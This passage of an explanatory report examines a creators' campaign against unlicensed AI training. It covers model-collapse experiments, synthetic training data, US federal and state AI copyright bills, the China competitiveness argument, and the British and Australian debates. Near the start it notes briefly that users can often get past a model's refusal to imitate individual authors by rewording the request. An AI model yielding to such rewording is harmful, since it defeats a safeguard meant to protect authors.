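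The campaign can therefore use the evidence of lost sales to argue that developers should share their profits with the people whose work they used for training. But it can't promise that licences will bring the sales back. Creators would also need limits on what AI services produce or on how websites display it. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for human and AI art and limits on mass uploads. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that models should refuse to imitate individual authors, though they admit that users can often avoid a refusal by rewording the request. A large rightsholder could write some of these limits into a licence, as the record labels have done with Suno and Udio. An illustrator on Pixiv lacks that power and would have to rely on the website or on legislators.

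## Whether low-quality AI content makes later models worse

The campaign also warns that slop will crowd out new human work and cause model collapse, the decline of models trained on AI output. Experiments provide strong evidence against the strong version of this warning, that later models will get worse. They provide moderate evidence for a weaker version, that developers will still need new human work even if later models don't get worse.

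### A bell curve that copies itself

The mechanism is easiest to see in a bell curve, which is a very simple generative model. Suppose someone measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them, and throws the measurements away. She then draws 100 made-up heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

The standard way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its centre is the sample's average, and its variance is the average squared distance from that centre. But the sample's average makes those squared distances as small as possible, so the fitted curve is on average slightly too narrow. With n samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, and very tall and very short people disappear first. If n is 100, each round keeps 99% of the expected variance, and 100 rounds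 keep 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Samples per round | Variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) explains that dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The expected variance then stays constant, but each round still multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a long series of these factors usually shrinks it. For example, a 50% gain followed by a 50% loss leaves 75% of the original. In a few runs the variance grows enough to keep the average constant, while in nearly all the others it falls towards zero.

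Words disappear in a similar way. Under Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds of copying, while a word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive. This part of the theory should worry artists most, because unusual work disappears first. But the process is slow. The curve takes roughly n rounds to collapse, and language models learn from trillions of words. No developer has trained anywhere near that many generations of models.

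### The experiment in *Nature*

The warning became famous in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, they had the model write the next 64, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, had it write another, and repeated the process for up to nine generations.

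"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" trained each model on text generated by the previous one and used perplexity to measure the decline. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. When none of the original articles were kept in the training data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, which means the probability the model typically gave to the correct token fell from about 5% to 3.6%. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model produced muddled architectural history, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

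In a second version, they mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data. Performance then declined only slightly.

The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model as well as in a bell curve. But the model was tiny by commercial standards, and in the version with the larger decline, each generation learned only from its predecessor's writing. An AI company has no reason to train that way, since it can keep its old data. The campaign's forecast more closely resembles the version with the smaller decline, because existing books and recordings would remain even if every artist stopped work tomorrow.

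### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested that difference in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small language models on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. When they replaced the old stories with the new ones, the error rose with each generation, but when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, it stayed the same or fell.

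The second series had more training data, but that doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers replaced the original stories with the same amount of purely synthetic text, the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the effect of keeping the first collection and provides little evidence about human writing in particular.

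The paper also explains the result with a simple model in which each generation fits a straight line to noisy data. If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times the original. If data accumulates, the pool in round i is i times as large, and that round adds only 1/i² as much error. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64 times the original error.

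The results were less reassuring for image models. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them on photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly even though the researchers kept all the data. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but lost details like glasses and accessories. This is much milder than collapse, but it is close to what the campaign means by "bland".

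These experiments added no new human work after the first round. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a more realistic case, in which each new batch mixes real and machine-made data and the developer can't tell them apart. It proves that for the bell curve, if data accumulates, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original, where n is the number of initial samples. With 100 initial samples that is 98%, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. If every batch also contains a fixed share of real data, however small, the fitted curve converges on the true one.

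That can take a long time, though, if most of each batch is machine-made. When less than half is, the estimate of the average improves about as fast as it would with real data alone, so halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. When 90% is machine-made, the same mathematics implies that it takes about 32 times as much. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If the share keeps growing by 8 percentage points a year, as it has recently, it would pass half around the end of 2029. A bell curve is a poor guide to exactly when a language model would get worse, but the result gives developers a reason to care about the proportion of human work long before it approaches zero.

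### Why researchers still disagree

By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a theoretical paper, reports that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Different assumptions explain much of the conflict. In that paper, synthetic data comes from a different distribution than real data, which leaves an extra error in the trained model. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, the synthetic data gets more accurate as the pool grows. The web contains both kinds of synthetic data, since bad articles from 2023 stay online while newer models write better ones.

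Researchers also use the word "collapse" in different ways. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions across 28 papers, including any increase in error, an increase without limit, and the loss of rare material. Two groups disagreed about a graph in which an image model's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the model had got worse, while the other said the model had avoided collapse because it had stopped getting worse.

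Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare material, though nobody knows how much or how quickly. Schaeffer also co-wrote the study on accumulating data, so the conclusion is not independent of that work. It fits the experiments well, however, including the one in *Nature*, where keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the decline. It also suggests that the campaign emphasised the wrong part of the research, because the gradual loss of unusual styles is more plausible than models ceasing to work and would matter more to artists.

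### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers also filter web pages for quality and remove duplicates before training, though some junk gets through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined Nepenthes, a tool that website owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. It reproduced the filters behind FineWeb, a widely used public training collection, and found that 3% of the archived maze pages survived. It also found one such page in FineWeb itself, where the language filter had rated its nonsense as English with 98.5% confidence. Fluent but low-quality AI text is presumably harder to filter out than nonsense, but it should also do less damage.

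Developers now deliberately produce synthetic text for training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard component of language model training. Usually a model rewrites existing web pages in a more useful form, such as a tutorial, so the facts still come from the original page. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Hugging Face, generated more than a trillion tokens this way and trained small models on the results. A model trained on the best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.77 on their combined benchmark.

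| Form of the rewritten text | Score with rewritten text only | Score with half rewritten, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Three of the four forms of rewritten text did worse than ordinary web text when used alone, and all four did better when mixed with it. The rewritten text helped with factual knowledge and reading comprehension, but the models needed the original pages for everyday language and common sense. Models also learned more from varied text. One generator followed its instructions perfectly but began 115 of 1,000 outputs with the same words, and models learned less from it than from a generator that followed instructions less closely but repeated itself less.

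Meta's researchers reached a similar conclusion after training more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Models learned no faster from rewritten text alone than from web text, but when there was plenty of data, a mix of one third rewritten and two thirds natural text let them reach the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster. The researchers found the best synthetic share to be about 30%, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores at 60–80%. The best mix is evidently still uncertain, but both studies found that some synthetic text improves a model, the opposite of what the campaign's warning would suggest.

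For *It's All Training* (2026), the French AI company PleIAs and its academic partners turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and exercises, and trained models on nothing else. Their model with about 600 million parameters beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational PDFs, by 11 to 17 percentage points. It did much less well on tests of broad knowledge from the web. The dataset's value is also disputed, since it scored only 10.03 in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues, well below ordinary web text. The software that generated the exercises had learned from a leading commercial model, so the new models probably drew indirectly on a great deal of other human writing.

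Models have kept getting better even as AI text went from almost nothing in 2022 to about a quarter of web pages in 2026. Turgeman and Tirer describe the improvement in generative models over time as dramatic. Developers were also spending far more on computing, so models might have improved even faster on a cleaner web. But anyone who predicts that slop will ruin later models has to explain why several years of rapidly growing slop haven't done so.

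### What new human work is worth to developers

The evidence for the weaker claim is better, but most of it concerns human work in general rather than new work. A developer that needs natural text to mix with synthetic text can reuse existing books and web pages. None of these experiments measured how much a model gains from another year of novels, songs or illustrations. The language benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so a model's stories could become duller with little effect on its scores. In the experiment on imitating famous authors, training on an author's complete works greatly improved a model's literary style, but those books already existed.

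New facts clearly require new human work. A model can reword an election report in many ways, but somebody has to report the result first. Even PleIAs added 130 documents to its Wikipedia articles, partly to cover recent events and research. This need gives news publishers a stronger position than novelists have. But copyright doesn't cover facts, so publishers have the least power to withhold the part of new journalism that developers need most.

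Developers may also find it worth paying for text that is reliably human-written. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of genuine human activity to grow more valuable as AI text spread, and warned that nobody knew how to track the origin of web content at scale. A publisher that can guarantee who wrote its books could save a developer some of the work of tracing where text came from. It would have to check its authors' work carefully, though, now that more than half of Amazon's new e-books seem to contain AI text.

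Developers are willing to spend money on human writing. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported, in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up used books"), that AI companies were ordering between 1,000 and a million second-hand books at a time, and that some booksellers' sales had risen fivefold within months. But authors earn nothing from sales of used copies, so this spending does not help them write another book. Even a developer that wants a steady supply of new novels has little reason to pay for it alone, because its competitors could train on the same novels. This is a better argument for making all developers contribute, through licences or a levy, than the prediction that their models will collapse.

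## Congress, state AI laws and the argument about American competitiveness

Only Congress could impose a levy on every AI developer. It could also end the fair use dispute by requiring licences for training or exempting training from copyright. The organisers of "Stealing Isn't Innovation" feared an exemption and told creators "We can stop it" in their advance notice on script.ie.

### Who was trying to change the law

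The notice did not name a bill, and it is hard to find one that fits. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reviewed the main copyright proposals in November, and all of them would add to developers' duties.

Developers had sought help mainly from the White House. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the administration to protect American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies lost fair use. OpenAI believes that fair use already covers training, so it presented its request as keeping the law as it was. President Trump took up the same theme that July, saying that paying for every article or book a model learns from was "not doable". In December he told his advisers to draft a national AI law, but nobody outside the government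 knew what it would do about copyright.

The campaign therefore had good reason to worry in January 2026, though its notice implied a more definite threat than anyone had made in public. Some of its allies went further. The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, accused the White House "AI czar", then David Sacks, of wanting to legalise the taking of artists' work and warned of "retroactive immunity". IPWatchdog's article defending the campaign cited demands from the AI world to delete all intellectual property law. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey had posted that slogan in April 2025 and Elon Musk had agreed with him, but it was not a legislative proposal.

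Two months after the campaign's launch, the administration published its own proposals in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wrote that it believes training does not violate copyright law, but that the courts should resolve the question and Congress should do nothing to influence them. Either an exemption for training or a law requiring licences would go against that advice.

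In September the Justice Department asked a New York court to resolve the question in the developers' favour, although the administration had earlier told Congress to stay out of the dispute. This was a more serious setback for the campaign than any bill, because it can't use lobbying or advertising to sway a judge or change a precedent.

### The fight over state laws

The developers did want Congress to set a single national rule in place of the AI laws that many states have passed or proposed. Congress can do this through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

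In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, feared the bill would block her state's new law on imitated voices. She negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz that exempted laws protecting people's voices and likenesses, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

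Supporters tried again that autumn and failed (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). On December 11 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't cancel a state law, so headlines about the order exaggerated its power. It told the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them. It also asked for a draft national law. *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation With Limited Exceptions* lists the kinds of state law that the draft had to leave alone, including those on child safety and on a state's own use of AI. Laws on artists' voices and training data were not on the list.

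Since then, members of Congress have tried to make preemption more acceptable by adding federal safety rules. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would block state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and require the largest developers to be audited every six months. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

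| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement of most of them for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Federal lawsuits and pressure through funding | Signed, but can't repeal a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Congress would override those that impose "undue burdens" | A recommendation |
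| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | A three-year block on laws about AI development | Not passed |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Overridden, in return for federal safety rules | Not passed |

### What creators could lose

The federal Copyright Act already overrides state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright, so California could not require licences for AI training even if every bill to preempt state AI laws failed. Creators care about preemption because they use state law for things that copyright doesn't cover, and because a preemption bill could also change copyright law.

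State likeness laws are the best-known example. The White House would let states keep laws "of general applicability", so a singer could probably still sue under an old rule against exploiting anyone's identity in an ad. Newer laws written for AI would be less secure. Tennessee's liability rule for imitation software, for example, could conflict with the White House's view that states should not punish developers for what other people do with their models. A judge would have to decide whether that principle protects a company whose product has hardly any use besides imitation. Performers might lose protection if Congress preempted state laws without also passing the NO FAKES Act, which would give them a federal right in exchange.

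California's AB 2013 is more directly about training. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from, whether any of it is copyrighted, and whether they bought or licensed it. The White House thinks states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", and a law about what goes into a model very likely does that. The three-year block in the Obernolte–Trahan draft could also cover it. Trump's executive order told officials to look for state laws that force AI companies to disclose information in ways that might violate their free speech rights. The AI company xAI made that complaint, along with others, about AB 2013 when it sued California in December 2025.

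Creators would lose less than they might think if AB 2013 no longer applied, because a developer can comply by describing its datasets in general terms, without listing individual works. An illustrator could learn that a company trained on copyrighted pictures from the web, which she probably already assumed, but not whether it used hers. The law is more useful as a precedent, since other states could copy it and require more detail.

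The risk of a copyright exemption is harder to judge. The moratorium of 2025 was a short passage in a very large budget bill, and an exemption for training would need only a sentence or two. AI companies want preemption enough to make concessions for it, and unpopular provisions sometimes become law through late-night bargaining over a long bill. But creators can bargain too. In March 2026 Blackburn released a discussion draft of a national AI law that would also make developers liable for training on copyrighted work. Alston Privacy lists copyright among the draft's main differences from the White House framework. An exemption would have to get past her and the other senators in both parties who have sponsored bills for creators.

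### The bills creators favour

Some of these bills would let creators find out about AI training on their work, while others would let them stop it.

Under the TRAIN Act, she could swear that she believes this in good faith and get a subpoena from a court clerk. The developer would have to give her copies or records that identify her work. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the pictures until it proved otherwise. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, leads it in the Senate.

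The CLEAR Act, which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026, would require developers to file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works they had trained a model on before releasing it. Copyright owners would then not have to ask developers for this information. The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), a group that lobbies for strong intellectual property rights, welcomed the bill the day it was introduced.

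The COPIED Act is about provenance information, a digital label that records where a file came from. If the illustrator attached such a label to her pictures, a developer would need her consent to train on them and would have to meet her terms.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have made the most far-reaching proposal. *Hawley Says Congress Must Step in to Fix AI Companies' Mass Theft* (McDermott, 2025) covers the July 2025 hearing at which Hawley called for Congress to act. Five days later, the two senators introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue anyone who used their copyrighted work or personal data without express prior consent.

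| Bill | What the developer must do | What the illustrator gets if training is fair use |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | Answer her subpoena | Proof that it used her work, but no payment |
| CLEAR Act | File a notice before release | Public information, but no payment |
| COPIED Act | Get consent for labelled works | A claim for pictures she had labelled |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Get consent for all works and personal data | A claim of at least $1,000 |

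The first two bills matter most if the courts rule for creators. An author can't sue over copying she doesn't know about, and today she may have to wait for someone else's lawsuit to reveal it, as the authors in the Anthropic settlement did. If training turns out to be fair use, knowing about the copying would help her little more than AB 2013 does.

The TRAIN Act's subpoenas would also burden AI developers. A clerk would issue them without a judge reviewing the evidence, and the developer of a popular model might receive hundreds of thousands of requests. OpenAI could presumably build a search tool to answer them. A university that had released a model for research might find that much harder, although a single public notice under the CLEAR Act would spare it most of the individual requests.

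In practice, the COPIED Act would give new protection only to labelled files. It therefore resembles an opt-out rule, since creators would have to act to get that protection. A novelist whose publisher sold only printed copies in 1995, for example, would have no file to label.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a claim separate from copyright infringement, so developers couldn't rely on fair use as they do now. The bill comes closest to what the campaign wants but is also the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. The Supreme Court has described fair use as one of the features that reconcile copyright with free speech, so opponents could object that a law giving owners similar control without fair use removes that safeguard. The bill could also cover plagiarism detectors and academic studies of novels, unless Congress added exceptions that the campaign opposes in principle.

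The campaign has asked for less than its members have. According to IPWatchdog's launch report, it wants licensing, strong enforcement and a right for creators to keep their work out of training, but these demands are not tied to a particular bill. Giella lists SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild as supporters of the TRAIN Act, and the coalition lobbies mainly for the NO FAKES Act. Signing the artists' statement did not mean endorsing either bill. The Authors Guild told its members that the campaign demanded an end to training on unlicensed creative work, but a developer could comply fully with the TRAIN Act and continue that training.

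Some opponents think Congress should leave copyright alone even if it regulates AI in other ways. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026), EFF cautions that the lawsuits only look like a fight between David and Goliath. That warning applies more strongly to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill than to a disclosure rule, which doesn't change anyone's rights to use a work.

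### The Congress of January 2027

None of these bills has become law, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the committees will have to start over.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which makes a simple preemption law less likely. House Democrats had rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours, although Trahan is herself a Democrat (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In October, leading Democrats presented their own plans, including a House draft that would make it easier to sue developers for harm (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The Senate plan came from Maria Cantwell, the lead sponsor of the COPIED Act. She is the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee and would normally succeed Cruz as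 its chair.

Cantwell and her colleagues still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. The administration opposes any law that would settle the fair use question, so Trump would probably veto Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. A disclosure rule has a better chance because it would leave that question to the courts.

One White House proposal, to let rightsholders negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law, could help small creators. If a thousand independent illustrators agreed on a minimum price for their pictures today, a developer could accuse them of price-fixing. An exemption would remove that risk. But the White House also says Congress should not specify when a licence is required, so a developer that believes its training is fair use could refuse to negotiate with the group, as it can with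 each illustrator now.

Giella describes other possibilities for the new Congress, including compulsory licences and an opt-out system. The campaign opposes compulsory licences and would presumably oppose an opt-out system too, though it may have to reconsider if the courts rule for the developers.

### Would licences help China?

The argument from competition with China is roughly that Chinese developers train on whatever they can find, so if American companies have to pay for the same material or do without it, their models will be more expensive or worse, and China will take the lead.

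The Justice Department backed the competitiveness argument in September. In a brief, it argued that paid licences would put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that don't consistently respect US intellectual property law, according to Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI*. In a footnote, the department took no position on whether a licensing system was financially or practically feasible. That is a large omission, since the size of the disadvantage depends on how feasible licensing is.

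Licensing costs alone are unlikely to decide the AI race. Licensing every book in the Anthropic settlement for three years at HarperCollins's price would cost about $2.4 billion, but AI companies spend far more on computing. Anthropic will reportedly lease part of a proposed A$32 billion data-centre hub in Queensland, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

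Like OpenAI, the department argued that only the largest technology companies could afford licences. That weakens the argument about China, because the largest American companies compete most directly with Chinese developers. If they can pay, a licensing rule would hurt competition within the United States more than it would help China.

Refusals and delays are a more serious problem for American competitiveness than fees. If the law required permission for every web page, American developers would have much less text to train on than a Chinese company that ignored the law. This objection applies to the campaign's principle of permission for everything, taken literally. It applies much less to a rule limited to books, recordings and news from publishers with a licensing department, or to a statutory licence, which no owner can refuse.

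Much of the dispute has little to do with national power. Constantin (2026) reports in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* that the department called training a national security matter. That may be true of general models that can write code or help with research, but it is hard to see why the country's security depends on a song generator such as Suno, which has now switched its models to licensed music. Ross Intelligence also invoked the government's position in its appeal, though Chinese companies were not an obvious threat in the market for searching American court opinions.

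The premise about China is also too simple. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have barred developers of public generative AI services from infringing intellectual property rights when they train. American officials have reason to doubt that China enforces this rule on behalf of American authors. But on the Justice Department's own reading of fair use, a Chinese company could legally train on American novels in California, so the government can hardly object when the company does the same in China.

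A country could reduce the disadvantage by applying the same rule to every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. The European Union supports this approach in Recital 106 of its AI Act, on the grounds that no company should gain an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. Constantin contrasts the recital with the American position. A similar American rule would protect American developers from cheaper foreign rivals at home, but not in Brazil or Indonesia, and it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese model that anyone can download for free.

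The competitiveness argument is therefore a strong objection to requiring individual permission for the entire web, but a weak objection to paying publishers, labels and studios. OpenAI and the Justice Department mostly argue as if Congress had to choose between requiring individual permission and requiring no payment at all.

### The value of creative exports

The campaign replies that unlicensed training damages an industry in which the country already leads. In the press release reprinted by Allegro, the coalition claims that the "massive rip-off" endangers American jobs, growth and soft power. In campaign materials quoted by IPWatchdog, it even predicts a world with "no news, no art, no films, no music, no videos".

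Creators usually support this argument with figures about the size of their industries. In March 2025, more than 400 people in film and music, including Cate Blanchett, told the White House that arts and entertainment supported 2.3 million American jobs. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, whose members include the RIAA and the Motion Picture Association, estimated that the core copyright industries added $2.09 trillion to the economy in 2023, or 7.66% of the total, employed 11.6 million people, and sold $272.6 billion of products abroad.

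Those totals include software, so some of the exports the alliance counts come from the same technology companies the campaign accuses. The figures are also a poor measure of how many songs or films the country sells.

The technology companies' trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has an even larger figure. It calculated that industries relying on fair use made up 16% of the economy in 2014. It counted whole industries, although most of what they do would continue if fair use became narrower. Both sides' totals include software, so adding them together would count it twice.

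Neither set of figures measures what a licensing rule would change. If unlicensed training reduced the alliance's foreign sales by just 1%, the loss would be about $2.7 billion a year, more than the cost of three years of book licences in the earlier example. But nobody has shown that it has reduced exports at all. The best evidence of lost sales comes from stock pictures and illustration, where American exports are small, not from the films and recordings that give the country its cultural influence.

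Chinese competition is a problem for exporters as well as developers. If Congress required licences and Chinese companies ignored them, foreign listeners and readers could still choose cheap Chinese AI songs and books over American work. But a domestic licensing rule would put the United States in a better position to demand payment when foreign companies train on American films, which is a good reason for exporters to want one.

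The campaign also claims that developers need creators for America to keep its lead in AI. Even if developers need new human work, that doesn't mean the country with the strictest licensing rule will have the best models.

### Britain and Australia

The campaign's organisers told artists that more than 1,000 musicians had "helped defeat" a similar proposal in Britain. In December 2024 the British government had said it would prefer to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians protested with a silent album. In the government's consultation, 88% of respondents wanted developers to need a licence in every case, while 3% supported the government's preferred option. These figures may not represent public opinion, because creators and their organisations had made a great effort to respond. By March 2026 ministers had dropped the preference.

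Creators in Britain won only a partial victory. AI companies did not get a copyright exception. The House of Lords tried repeatedly to make developers disclose what they train on, but Parliament passed the government's data bill in 2025 without that requirement, so creators gained no new way to find out who had used their work.

Neither Britain nor Australia has anything as broad as fair use, so developers there needed a new copyright exception, and creators could protect their position by stopping legislation. In the United States, fair use has already succeeded as a defence in two cases about training on books, so the campaign could still lose in court even if it stopped every bill in Congress.

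Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining in October 2025. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and promised that no company should train on Australian work "without the artist’s control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI companies, including Anthropic, were by then offering to invest billions of dollars in data centres in the hope of an exception. Two months after his promise, a senator published confidential papers showing that the government was considering two ways to allow training by default.

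One proposal would let a developer train on any Australian work that its owner had not digitally protected, once the developer had made deals with enough rights companies. The other would have the developer sign agreements with collecting societies, which would also cover non-members in the same field. Both were opt-out systems, but they could affect an illustrator without a publisher very differently. Under the first, a developer could pay a few big companies and then use her pictures for free, which is close to what critics of licensing in the United States fear. The second resembles an extended collective licence, and she might receive something if the society shared the money with non-members.

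Rightsholders opposed both plans. In an October letter published by News Media Alliance (2026), they objected that either one would "flip the default" so that companies could take work without permission. They also claimed that the United States does not allow AI companies to train on copyrighted work without negotiating. That claim was at best premature, since two American judges had already ruled for companies that did so. All 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance, a British coalition, sent a similar protest in *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026).

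In Australia, the music society APRA AMCOS started a campaign called "Not theirs to take" (The Point, *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, told AI companies, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports a poll of 1,524 adults, commissioned by the recording industry, in which 78% wanted to keep the current rule that companies need permission and 9% wanted to change it. Support for the current rule was at least 65% in every age, gender, income and education group. These margins are large even for an industry poll, but people may answer differently if a pollster mentions the investment the country could lose.

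That investment gives the companies some leverage. Information Age reports that an OpenAI executive said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training models in Australia until the country removes its copyright barriers. This is decent evidence that copyright law can affect where companies train, but weaker evidence for the claim about China, because a company that avoids Australia can train in the United States instead.

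The government had released no draft law by November 2, when the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) sent the prime minister another protest. It quoted his July statement that anything less than artists' control over the use and price of their work "is theft".
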